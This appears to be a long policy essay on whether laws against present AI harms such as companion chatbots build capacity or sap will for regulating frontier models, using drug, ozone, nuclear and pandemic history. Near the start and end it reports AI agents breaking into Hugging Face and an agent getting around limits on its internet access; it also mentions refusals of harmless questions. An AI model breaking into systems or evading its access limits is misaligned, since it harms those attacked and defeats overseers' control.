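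This is good evidence for only part of the capacity argument. Bonta is using unfair competition and nuisance laws that are much older than chatbots, as is the charity law that gave him power over OpenAI's restructuring. Work on chatbots contributed people who knew the company and a group of states used to acting together. Bonta might well have sued without them, since attorneys general have long pursued companies over data breaches, but the chatbot cases probably made his office quicker and better informed.

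The nuisance claim could be the most useful part of the suit. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If a court agrees, the state will be able to restrain a developer before anyone gets hurt, which is the power a chatbot regulator would find hardest to acquire.

Consumer law also has weaknesses against a frontier developer. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. The two named defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The state also wants an order that OpenAI test its models safely, but a judge in San Francisco has no staff who can tell whether a test environment is secure.

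A law against deception also works best against companies that make promises. OpenAI is vulnerable partly because it told people it took safety seriously. A developer that said nothing about its tests, or admitted that it might lose control of them, would be harder to accuse of misleading anyone, though it could still face the nuisance claim. If such lawsuits became common, lawyers might advise developers to publish fewer safety commitments.

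### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, may be a similar case. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. Thirteen months later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing.

The connection between the FTC's 2025 study and its current investigation is hard to establish. The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices in any business (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), and it has had that power since 1938. Its 2025 orders were for a study of seven companies, which did not include Anthropic, while the subpoenas belong to an investigation that could lead to penalties. The break-in at Hugging Face did not prompt the investigation, which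 had started before OpenAI disclosed the break-in (NDTV Profit, *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*). Complaints about chatbots may have prompted it, but the FTC has not said why it opened the investigation. If they did, this would be an example of an inquiry into present harms widening to cover rogue agents.

The agency also expects to examine METR, the research non-profit that helped OpenAI investigate the break-in. This may be justified, since METR works closely with the companies it evaluates. But METR's staff are among the few outsiders who have studied how these agents behave. If a consumer agency treated them as suspects, it could discourage them from helping when it needed them to deal with a more dangerous model.

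## Whether action on small harms raises or drains political will

An attorney general can enforce an existing consumer law against an AI developer without anyone's approval, but a new law on frontier AI needs legislators' votes. The capacity argument therefore assumes that governing present harms creates at least as much political will as it uses up. Its critics fear that a legislature will pass a law on chatbots and then consider AI dealt with.

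### Attention to extinction and to present harms

Most research on competition for attention examines whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The capacity argument depends instead on whether action on present harms makes people care less about extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction into four claims: that it attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write proposals about systems that don't exist yet. On investment, they accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. More investment could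 also pay for work on both present and extinction risks.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes individuals less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, all Americans except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was, and how much it would matter.

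| What people rated after reading about existential risk | Scale | Change in an earlier study | Change in the third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

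The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't reliably change their view of present harms. The 0.42-point drop is the only result that fits the charge that existential risk distracts from present harms. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third study.

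This is good evidence about how individuals react to a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about legislatures and foundations, which have to choose how to spend limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

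Institutions showed little sign of being distracted from present harms in 2023, when the risk of human extinction from AI was suddenly in the news. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant to the group. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. The British government's AI Safety Summit was a partial exception, because three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. But the organisers argued that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

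Google searches also show little sign of a trade-off. From January 2022 to late 2023, controlling for general interest in AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Searches for most other present harms and the people who campaign on them barely changed. These are correlations, and a single news story could have affected several of the searches.

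None of this shows what happens to concern about extinction when a government acts on present harms. Hoes and Gilardi came closest to testing this, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. Their article doesn't estimate how the reading affected those ratings, but the data are public, so another researcher could. That would still be an imperfect test, because reading that deepfakes are a problem might make someone more worried about AI in general, whereas reading that Congress has dealt with deepfakes might reassure them.

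No published experiment appears to have tested whether such reassurance lowers concern about extinction, although one would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could tell half of their respondents that their state had just passed a strict law on companion chatbots, then ask everyone whether they supported limits on frontier models. With about 1,600 people in each half, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 45%.

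### Which harms make people act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. The researchers scored each harm by how far it moved people to act. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

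The scores probably show how each harm compared with the others, since the leading harm scored exactly 100, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act to prevent it. The trial measured what people did soon after reading about a harm, which may not predict whether they will still be campaigning a year later.

Social Change Lab has a stake in the subject. In its earlier Manifund funding proposal for experiments of this kind, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. But those campaigners would hardly have wanted a low score for extinction, and the group had registered its methods in advance.

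Worry and action can also have different causes. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) infers from this that AI warfare is the issue most likely to lead to protest. This doesn't follow, because people may be terrified of a weapon and have no idea how to stop it. A data centre is easier to oppose because it has a specific location and needs planning permission. In early 2026, over 1,800 people signed a petition against one in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project ended soon afterwards. Britain's biggest AI protest, held in London that February, drew about 300 people at its peak, although marching takes far more effort than signing a petition.

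*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports an earlier message test with 1,063 people, in which extinction also moved people least, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. It suggests that extinction moves people less because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. It recommends campaigning on everyday harms to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for broader rules. The test supports using everyday harms to mobilise people, but it doesn't show that this would create demand for broader rules. For example, a parent who signs a petition about chatbots may not want limits on frontier models.

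There is some evidence that concern about one harm can increase support for AI regulation more generally. In an online experiment, the economist Abel Brodeur and his co-authors found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidising AI-enabled technology. But people who had just read about AI's electricity use may have been thinking of rules on electricity use, not rules on AI's other harms.

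Voters might also support frontier rules without worrying about extinction. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that respondents backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included stronger export controls on AI chips and a compulsory "kill switch" to turn AI off in a crisis. Engagious, which tests political messages, had less success persuading people to worry. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. A politician might therefore do better to propose the kill switch without mentioning extinction. But people lose nothing by approving of a kill switch in a survey, and support might fall once companies began to advertise against it.

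Separate campaigns don't automatically become a movement. A member of Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that resistance to AI was still scattered and local, whereas the climate movement had turned separate concerns into a worldwide demand. The London protest was an attempt to do the same for AI. PauseAI, which wants to halt frontier development, organised it with Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. The marchers included picture-book illustrators whose work AI companies had used and a graduate in computational intelligence worried about extinction.

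They agreed on slowing down, the kind of shared measure that Stix and Maas recommend to people who have different reasons for supporting it. But a citizens' assembly that PauseAI helped to create might reject PauseAI's main demand, choosing strict rules on data centres and copyright while letting frontier developers carry on.

### When a small measure replaces a large one

Researchers have tested whether small measures reduce support for larger ones in climate policy, but not in AI. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein describe six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax fell when a smaller measure was also available, a "nudge" that would put households on green electricity unless they opted out.

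Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax, and people still liked it.

People's own efforts can have a similar effect. In survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, published in 2017, Seth Werfel asked some participants, chosen at random, to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. They were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among people who had done more. Listing their efforts seems to have made them feel that the country had already made enough progress.

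The nudge experiments are the better guide to AI because they compare two public policies. But a green electricity scheme and a carbon tax both reduce emissions, so one can partly replace the other. A chatbot law and a frontier law deal with different dangers, and voters who understand this have no reason to think the first makes the second unnecessary. Crowding out is more likely among voters who think of "AI regulation" as a single task. Households also pay a carbon tax directly, while a few large companies would pay most of the cost of a frontier law. Voters therefore have less reason to look for a cheap substitute, though legislators who depend on those companies for donations may be eager to find one.

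Werfel's result applies more narrowly. The closest AI equivalent is a parent who sets up controls on a teenager's chatbot and then feels less need for a law. The result suggests that campaigns urging people to protect themselves could weaken support for regulation.

Even a small crowding-out effect could matter. Suppose a chatbot law would give 5% as much protection against extinction as a frontier law, and the protections are additive. If passing the chatbot law lowered the frontier law's chance of passing by more than 5 percentage points, the chatbot law would increase existential risk on balance. Surveys can't measure that chance directly, since a bill may pass with modest public support or fail even when a large majority of the public supports it.

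The remedy that worked in the carbon experiments would be easy to try here. The sponsor of a chatbot bill could say openly that the bill does nothing to stop a frontier model from escaping or helping to make a weapon. But sponsors usually have an incentive not to say so, because a bill that "makes AI safe" sounds more impressive than one that makes chatbots safer for teenagers.

### When a small measure prepares the way

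Research on policy sequencing reaches a more hopeful conclusion. *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (Pahle et al., 2018) draws on the experience of Germany and California to argue that early policies can remove the obstacles to stricter ones. Germany, for example, guaranteed generous prices for renewable electricity when solar panels were still expensive. This encouraged companies to build more panels, which helped bring down their price. The guarantee also created an industry that made money from climate policy and would defend it.

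In sequencing, a small early policy leads to a larger one only if it removes an obstacle, such as high costs, powerful opponents or the lack of a capable agency. Pahle and colleagues use their two cases to illustrate this idea, so the cases can't show how often sequences succeed or stop after the first step.

A chatbot law would remove some of the obstacles to a frontier law. It could create a capable agency, and auditing firms that had hired staff to test chatbots would have a commercial reason to support compulsory audits of other models. But it wouldn't reduce developers' main losses from limits on frontier models, which are revenue and their lead over rivals. It might also create opponents, because Germany's early policy paid companies to act, whereas a chatbot law restricts them, and some of those companies also build frontier models. By this reasoning, public money for better safety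 tests would be closer to the German policy than a chatbot law is, because it could make later rules cheaper to obey and create firms that want them.

The two bodies of research are compatible because they cover different timescales. Hagmann and colleagues measured what people thought within minutes of hearing about a policy, while Pahle and colleagues describe changes in industries and governments over many years. A chatbot law could lower support for a law on frontier AI at first and still make one easier to pass ten years later. For anyone who expects superintelligence within five years, that benefit would probably come too late.

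### The fight over state AI laws

A dispute in Congress tested whether concern for children can protect rules on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Republican who led the effort in the Senate, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. State attorneys general and governors from both parties objected, as did child-safety groups, musicians and people worried about catastrophic risk.

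Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, brought about the moratorium's defeat. At the end of June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that would have spared state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, as long as they didn't burden AI too heavily. She withdrew her support a day later, saying that the wording could still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed removing the moratorium altogether, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost.

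This is the best example so far of concern about present harms helping to protect rules on frontier AI models. California's SB 53 became law less than three months later. Under the moratorium, the state might have had to choose between enforcing that law and receiving federal broadband money. Senators who voted to let states protect children also left California free to regulate frontier models, whether they meant to or not.

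But frontier laws only narrowly escaped the moratorium. The senator whose objections defeated it had agreed to a compromise that would have exempted child-safety laws but not frontier laws. She abandoned the compromise because she thought the exemption for children was too weak, and a stronger one might have satisfied her.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 included a similar exemption. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome laws, and called for a draft federal law to override them. The draft was to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The order made no exception for laws on catastrophic risk. The exemption applied only to the proposed federal law, so it didn't formally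 stop the task force from challenging a child-safety law.

Later proposals have more clearly separated protecting children from regulating frontier models. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children, but stop them from regulating how companies develop AI. A draft bill that Blackburn published the same month would impose duties to protect children from chatbots. It would also pre-empt state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models and set federal rules instead. Someone worried about extinction could welcome strong federal rules, which would cover developers in every state. But Congress might weaken those rules before passing the bill and keep the pre-emption.

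Once politicians have learned to write such an exemption, child-safety campaigners can get what they want without defending frontier laws. Putting both in the same bill is the obvious way to prevent this. Utah's proposed AI Transparency Act would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. Even with these provisions and a Republican sponsor, the White House attacked the bill. The Contentious Politics of AI Network records that the attack led to a large billboard campaign in Utah against the White House. The child-safety provisions may have made the bill more popular there, but they didn't protect it from the administration.

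### When a present harm brings the wrong enemies

Linking the two causes can also spread hostility from one to the other. Paul Christiano raised this worry in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* (2022), published soon after ChatGPT appeared. By alignment he meant the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. He thought this problem was important mainly because failure could lead to human extinction. Companies were using some alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, and he feared that people annoyed by these chatbots would turn against alignment research.

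One can accept Christiano's argument without thinking that inoffensive chatbots are bad. A company can use alignment techniques to make its model either polite or rude. But someone whose harmless question ChatGPT has refused may associate "AI safety" with the refusal.

Laws against AI bias have given opponents an argument against AI laws in general. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. His December order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force AI models to produce false results. The administration used that complaint to help justify action against state AI laws in general, including laws on frontier models that don't address discrimination. It also had commercial reasons to oppose state laws, so it might have acted without Colorado's example, but the example made it easier to present all such laws as political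 interference.

Political conflict may also make fewer people willing to campaign. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, which also recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs, but concluded that politicising the issue makes people harder to mobilise. If this also applies to AI safety, campaigners for frontier laws have reason to be careful about which present harms they take up. Child safety has kept support in both parties. For example, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, jointly proposed a ban on AI companions for minors. Algorithmic bias divides the parties much more, so an alliance built around it could lose Republican votes for a frontier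 law, even though the same auditors might be able to test for both bias and catastrophic risks.

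## What other dangers show about moving from smaller problems to larger ones

Few governments have laws on both chatbots and frontier models, and none has had them for long, so it is too early to tell whether one kind of law leads to the other. Other dangers have longer histories. Governments dealt with poisonous medicines before thalidomide, the ozone layer before the climate, nuclear fallout before the spread of nuclear weapons, and SARS before COVID-19. Success with the earlier problem helped a lot with the later one in some cases and very little in others.

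### From a poisonous syrup to thalidomide

In the autumn of 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and no law required it to test the mixture. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They could seize the medicine only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

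Congress already had a bill that would help. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) recounts that most of the arguments over replacing the 1906 law were settled by 1937, but the bill had stalled. The deaths revived it, and the resulting 1938 Act made companies prove that a new drug was safe before they sold it. According to *Elixirs, diluents*, a history of the case, this changed the FDA from a policing agency that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs into one that increasingly evaluated new ones.

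In September 1960 a company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. She thought the evidence of safety was poor, and used her power under the 1938 Act to keep asking for more. She was still asking in November 1961, when doctors in Germany connected the drug with severe birth defects. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 cases worldwide. Kelsey also had experience of the earlier disaster. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* credits her with identifying the poison in the 1937 elixir when she was at the University of Chicago.

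The case strongly supports the capacity argument. Congress created a power because of a poisonous solvent, and 22 years later that power protected Americans from a danger nobody had in mind in 1938. But the power wasn't enough by itself. Canada also required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it still let thalidomide go on sale in 1961.

The 1938 Act also left a gap, because it covered sales but not trials. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in an unregulated trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for models that are still in testing. Congress closed the gap for drugs in 1962 by requiring companies to submit a plan for safe trials in advance. University of Chicago Magazine's *keeping watch* points out that Congress had been debating such amendments for years, so in 1962, as in 1938,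 lawmakers had proposals ready when the public became alarmed. Both times, though, Congress acted only after people had suffered, which would be too late for a danger that allows no second try.

### From the ozone layer to the climate

In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. American shoppers soon cut demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the American government banned most sprays containing CFCs. European governments resisted until scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs worldwide. Twenty years later, 183 countries had ratified it, and emissions of the chemicals that damage ozone had fallen by over 95%.

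The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 took much the same form for greenhouse gases as the Montreal Protocol had for ozone-depleting ones. In both cases governments first agreed on a general convention and then added a protocol with binding targets and dates. Both protocols put several gases on a common scale and demanded more of rich countries. But Kyoto didn't copy Montreal's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. The US Senate had voted 95–0 against a treaty of this kind a few months before Kyoto was adopted, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The countries that stayed in met their targets for 2012, some by buying credits from elsewhere, but global emissions kept rising.

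*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) explains the difference mainly by what the United States expected to gain and lose. Let *c* be the cost of a treaty's limits to a country, *b* the country's gain from its own compliance, and *B* its extra gain if everyone else complies too.

- If *b* > *c*, the country should act even if nobody else does.
- If *b* < *c* < *b* + *B*, it gains from a treaty that everyone obeys, but gains even more if the others obey and it doesn't. This is the prisoner's dilemma that treaties usually have to solve.
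- If *c* > *b* + *B*, it is better off without the treaty.

For the United States, ozone depletion was the first kind of problem. Government analysts expected more than five million extra deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nothing was done, and controls were cheap. American officials thought the Kyoto Protocol was the third kind, because they estimated that the country would lose by complying even if that ensured every other country complied too. Sunstein doesn't endorse those estimates, and he thinks a better climate treaty would be in the world's interest.

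Magraw (2008) replied that this account underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more far-reaching the remedies have to be. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. Frontier AI is more like CFCs in this respect, because only a few companies can train the most capable models.

The Montreal Protocol eventually helped the climate directly. Many companies had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, in Kigali, governments amended the protocol to cut HFCs as well, and the US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The same industry had to change the same products again, in a similar way. Governments could therefore readily extend the treaty to the part of climate change that most resembled the ozone problem.

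Drawing on the climate movement, the blog post *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends building organisations and relationships with politicians over many years. It also recommends winning some early victories to create momentum, even if they do little about the largest risks. It acknowledges the worry that small wins relieve the pressure for larger ones, but argues that the history of climate policy and other successful movements doesn't support this. The history of nuclear testing is harder to reconcile with that argument.

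### From fallout to the arms race

In the 1950s, American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive fallout far beyond the test sites. By 1959 strontium-90 was appearing in American wheat and milk, and 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing. The two governments tried to negotiate a complete ban, but the Soviets would accept only two or three inspections and the Americans wanted more. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, but underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspectors, as JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and negotiators finished it in less than two weeks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963.

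These counts come from the yearly figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. The atmospheric tests include a few under water.

| Countries | Atmospheric, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Atmospheric, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 457 | 136 | 0 | 1,199 |
| France and China (did not sign) | 4 | 5 | 69 | 177 |

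The three signatories obeyed the treaty and kept testing underground. Together they averaged 31 tests a year up to 1963 and 41 a year from 1964 until the last of them stopped in 1992. The early average is low partly because they halted testing from 1958 to 1961, so the treaty probably didn't speed up testing, but it clearly didn't slow it much. To win his generals' support for the treaty, President Kennedy had promised them an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*). The world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986.

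Kimball and Boese also think that the treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban, because it ended the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. There is good evidence that the pressure fell. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by 1965. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

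It is harder to show that the treaty was the reason. The Cuban missile crisis had ended peacefully and relations between Washington and Moscow were improving, so people had some reason to think war less likely. An editor who noticed the change of mood in January 1964 mentioned these causes alongside the treaty. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that many campaigners were exhausted after a decade of protest. The treaty probably contributed, since many of these groups had campaigned against testing and the public believed the problem was being solved, but nobody can say how much. A complete ban was not adopted until 1996 and has still not entered into force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

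Others credit the 1963 test ban with opening the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The later treaty's preamble refers to the test ban, and the ban showed that bitter enemies could make an agreement and keep it. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the ban also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. But the United Nations had already called for a treaty against their spread in 1961. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a rival view from Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. On this view, the superpowers might have agreed on it without the test ban.

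The two claims are compatible, because the test ban could have made the next treaty easier for diplomats while making a complete ban less urgent for the public. The agreement that followed required little of the superpowers, and a complete ban, which would have restrained their own arms race, took another three decades.

The test ban is the nearest parallel to fixing a visible AI harm while the AI race continues. A chatbot law could protect teenagers, as the test ban protected children who drank milk, and still leave frontier developers free to continue their work. Companies might even offer to support such a law in exchange for that freedom, as the generals accepted the test ban in exchange for underground testing. The parallel isn't exact, because fallout came from the arms race itself, whereas many companion chatbots come from companies that have never trained a frontier model. Ending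 fallout was worth doing whatever happened to the arms race.

People who write about governing AI often draw on nuclear history, and Hatz reviews 43 works that do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors one of the clearest precedents for advanced AI, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes from several weapons treaties that an AI agreement would need robust ways to detect cheating. The test ban supports this conclusion, but it also suggests that governments may ban what they can easily check instead of what is most dangerous. Public chatbots are easier to check than unreleased models because anyone can test a public chatbot from outside the company.

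### From SARS to COVID-19

SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2003, most of them in East Asia, and MERS killed 38 in South Korea in 2015. Both diseases, like COVID-19, are caused by coronaviruses. After SARS, Taiwan set up a national command centre for epidemics, and it began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day it learned of the new outbreak there. South Korea had been short of tests during MERS, so it changed the law to let laboratories use new tests before full approval in an emergency. It authorised its first COVID test on 4 February 2020, when it knew of fewer than 20 cases.

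In both places officials used something they had built after an earlier epidemic, and by late 2021 both had very low death rates. But experience didn't guarantee success. Canada created a public health agency after SARS killed 44 people there, yet by late 2021 its death rate from COVID was more than ten times South Korea's. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS and did extremely well. Hong Kong, which SARS had hit hard, kept COVID out for two years but failed to vaccinate enough of its old people. When the virus spread there in early 2022, the city had one of the highest daily death rates of the pandemic.

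Formal preparedness was also a poor guide to how countries fared against COVID-19. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. They found no meaningful link between 12 measures of preparedness, which score such things as laboratories and plans for detecting outbreaks, and either infection rates or death rates among the infected. They adjusted infection rates for factors governments can't easily change, such as season, altitude and income, and death rates for age and other factors. The United States had ranked first on one of the preparedness measures in 2019.

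Countries with more trust did have fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut the world's infections by about 13%, and raising people's trust in each other to Denmark's level would have cut them by 40%. The study compares whole countries at one time, so it can't show that trust was the cause. Richer or less corrupt countries may differ in other ways that matter.

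The study also doesn't test whether experience of SARS helped. It measures earlier exposure to coronaviruses by counting the species of bats that carry them, which might indicate immunity but not what officials had learned. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found, in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, that better-prepared countries recorded more of their cases and deaths, which could make them look worse. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for under-reporting, but such adjustments are imperfect.

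A scorecard of AI laws, agencies and accredited auditors could mislead in the same way, because it wouldn't show whether leaders would use them in a crisis. The finding about trust may matter less for AI. Millions of people have to change their behaviour to stop an epidemic, but only a few companies would have to obey a limit on frontier models. Trust among those companies and their governments would probably matter more than the public's trust in any of them.

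### When capacity carries over

The capacity to handle smaller problems seems to carry over best to larger ones when the same people are involved, the same tool works, complying costs about as much as before, and there is time to learn.

| Step | Same actors? | Same instrument? | Similar cost? | Years between | Did capacity carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 drug law to thalidomide | Yes | Yes | Yes | 22 | Yes, for sales but not trials |
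| Montreal Protocol to Kyoto Protocol | Governments, but not industries | Mostly | No, much higher | 10 | Very little |
| Montreal Protocol to limits on HFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | 29 | Yes |
| Partial test ban to complete ban | Yes | No, it needed inspections | No, much higher | 33 | Very little |
| Partial test ban to Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partly | Partly | Yes, for the superpowers | 5 | Probably somewhat |
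| SARS and MERS to COVID-19 | Yes | Mostly | No, much higher | 17 and 5 | In Taiwan and South Korea, but much less in Canada |

Cost separates the successes from the failures better than any other factor. Epidemics are the exception, probably because governments could see people dying and would have paid almost anything to stop it. Success seems to depend on how the cost compares with what those who pay it expect to gain. However, these are only six steps, and it is easy to find conditions that fit when the outcomes are already known.

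AI meets some of the conditions. Several companies that make popular chatbots also train frontier models, but a national chatbot law doesn't involve foreign governments. The instruments are partly the same, since an agency could reuse its legal powers but few of its tests. The shortest interval in the table is five years, and people disagree about whether there will be even that much time with AI.

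Whether AI meets the condition on cost depends on the larger measure. Security rules, audits and incident reports would cost a frontier developer little compared with its revenue, so experience with chatbots should carry over to these measures fairly well, as experience with the drug law did to thalidomide. A limit on how capable models may become would deny developers what they are competing for. Moving from a chatbot law to such a limit would be more like moving from the Montreal Protocol to the Kyoto Protocol.

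A government's beliefs about whether it can control a superintelligent system could change this calculation. If it expects to lose control, it has reason to hold back even if others don't, as the United States did with CFCs. If it expects to keep control, it will see any limit as against its interests, as the United States saw the Kyoto Protocol. The ozone case shows that evidence can change minds, since DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, at first dismissed the theory that they damage the ozone layer but supported international limits in 1986.

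DuPont came to support limits on CFCs as it made progress on substitutes. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* doubts that the same can happen with AI, because safe systems are unlikely ever to be more profitable than unsafe ones. But companies accepted a ban on CFCs because the substitutes were good enough, even though they weren't cheaper. Research that made safe AI nearly as useful as unsafe AI might therefore do more to bring about a treaty on frontier AI than practice with chatbot laws would.

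## Whether the race can be slowed without institutions built on present harms

Supporters of the root-cause argument would rather slow the race directly than wait for chatbot laws to prepare governments for it. AI companies and governments tried to slow it several times in 2026. An agreement to slow down is reliable only if somebody can notice a developer breaking it, report the breach and make the developer stop. According to the capacity argument, governments can learn these skills by governing present harms, so it matters whether anyone involved in the 2026 attempts used skills learned that way.

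### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

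OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it planned to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It is unclear whether training has resumed.

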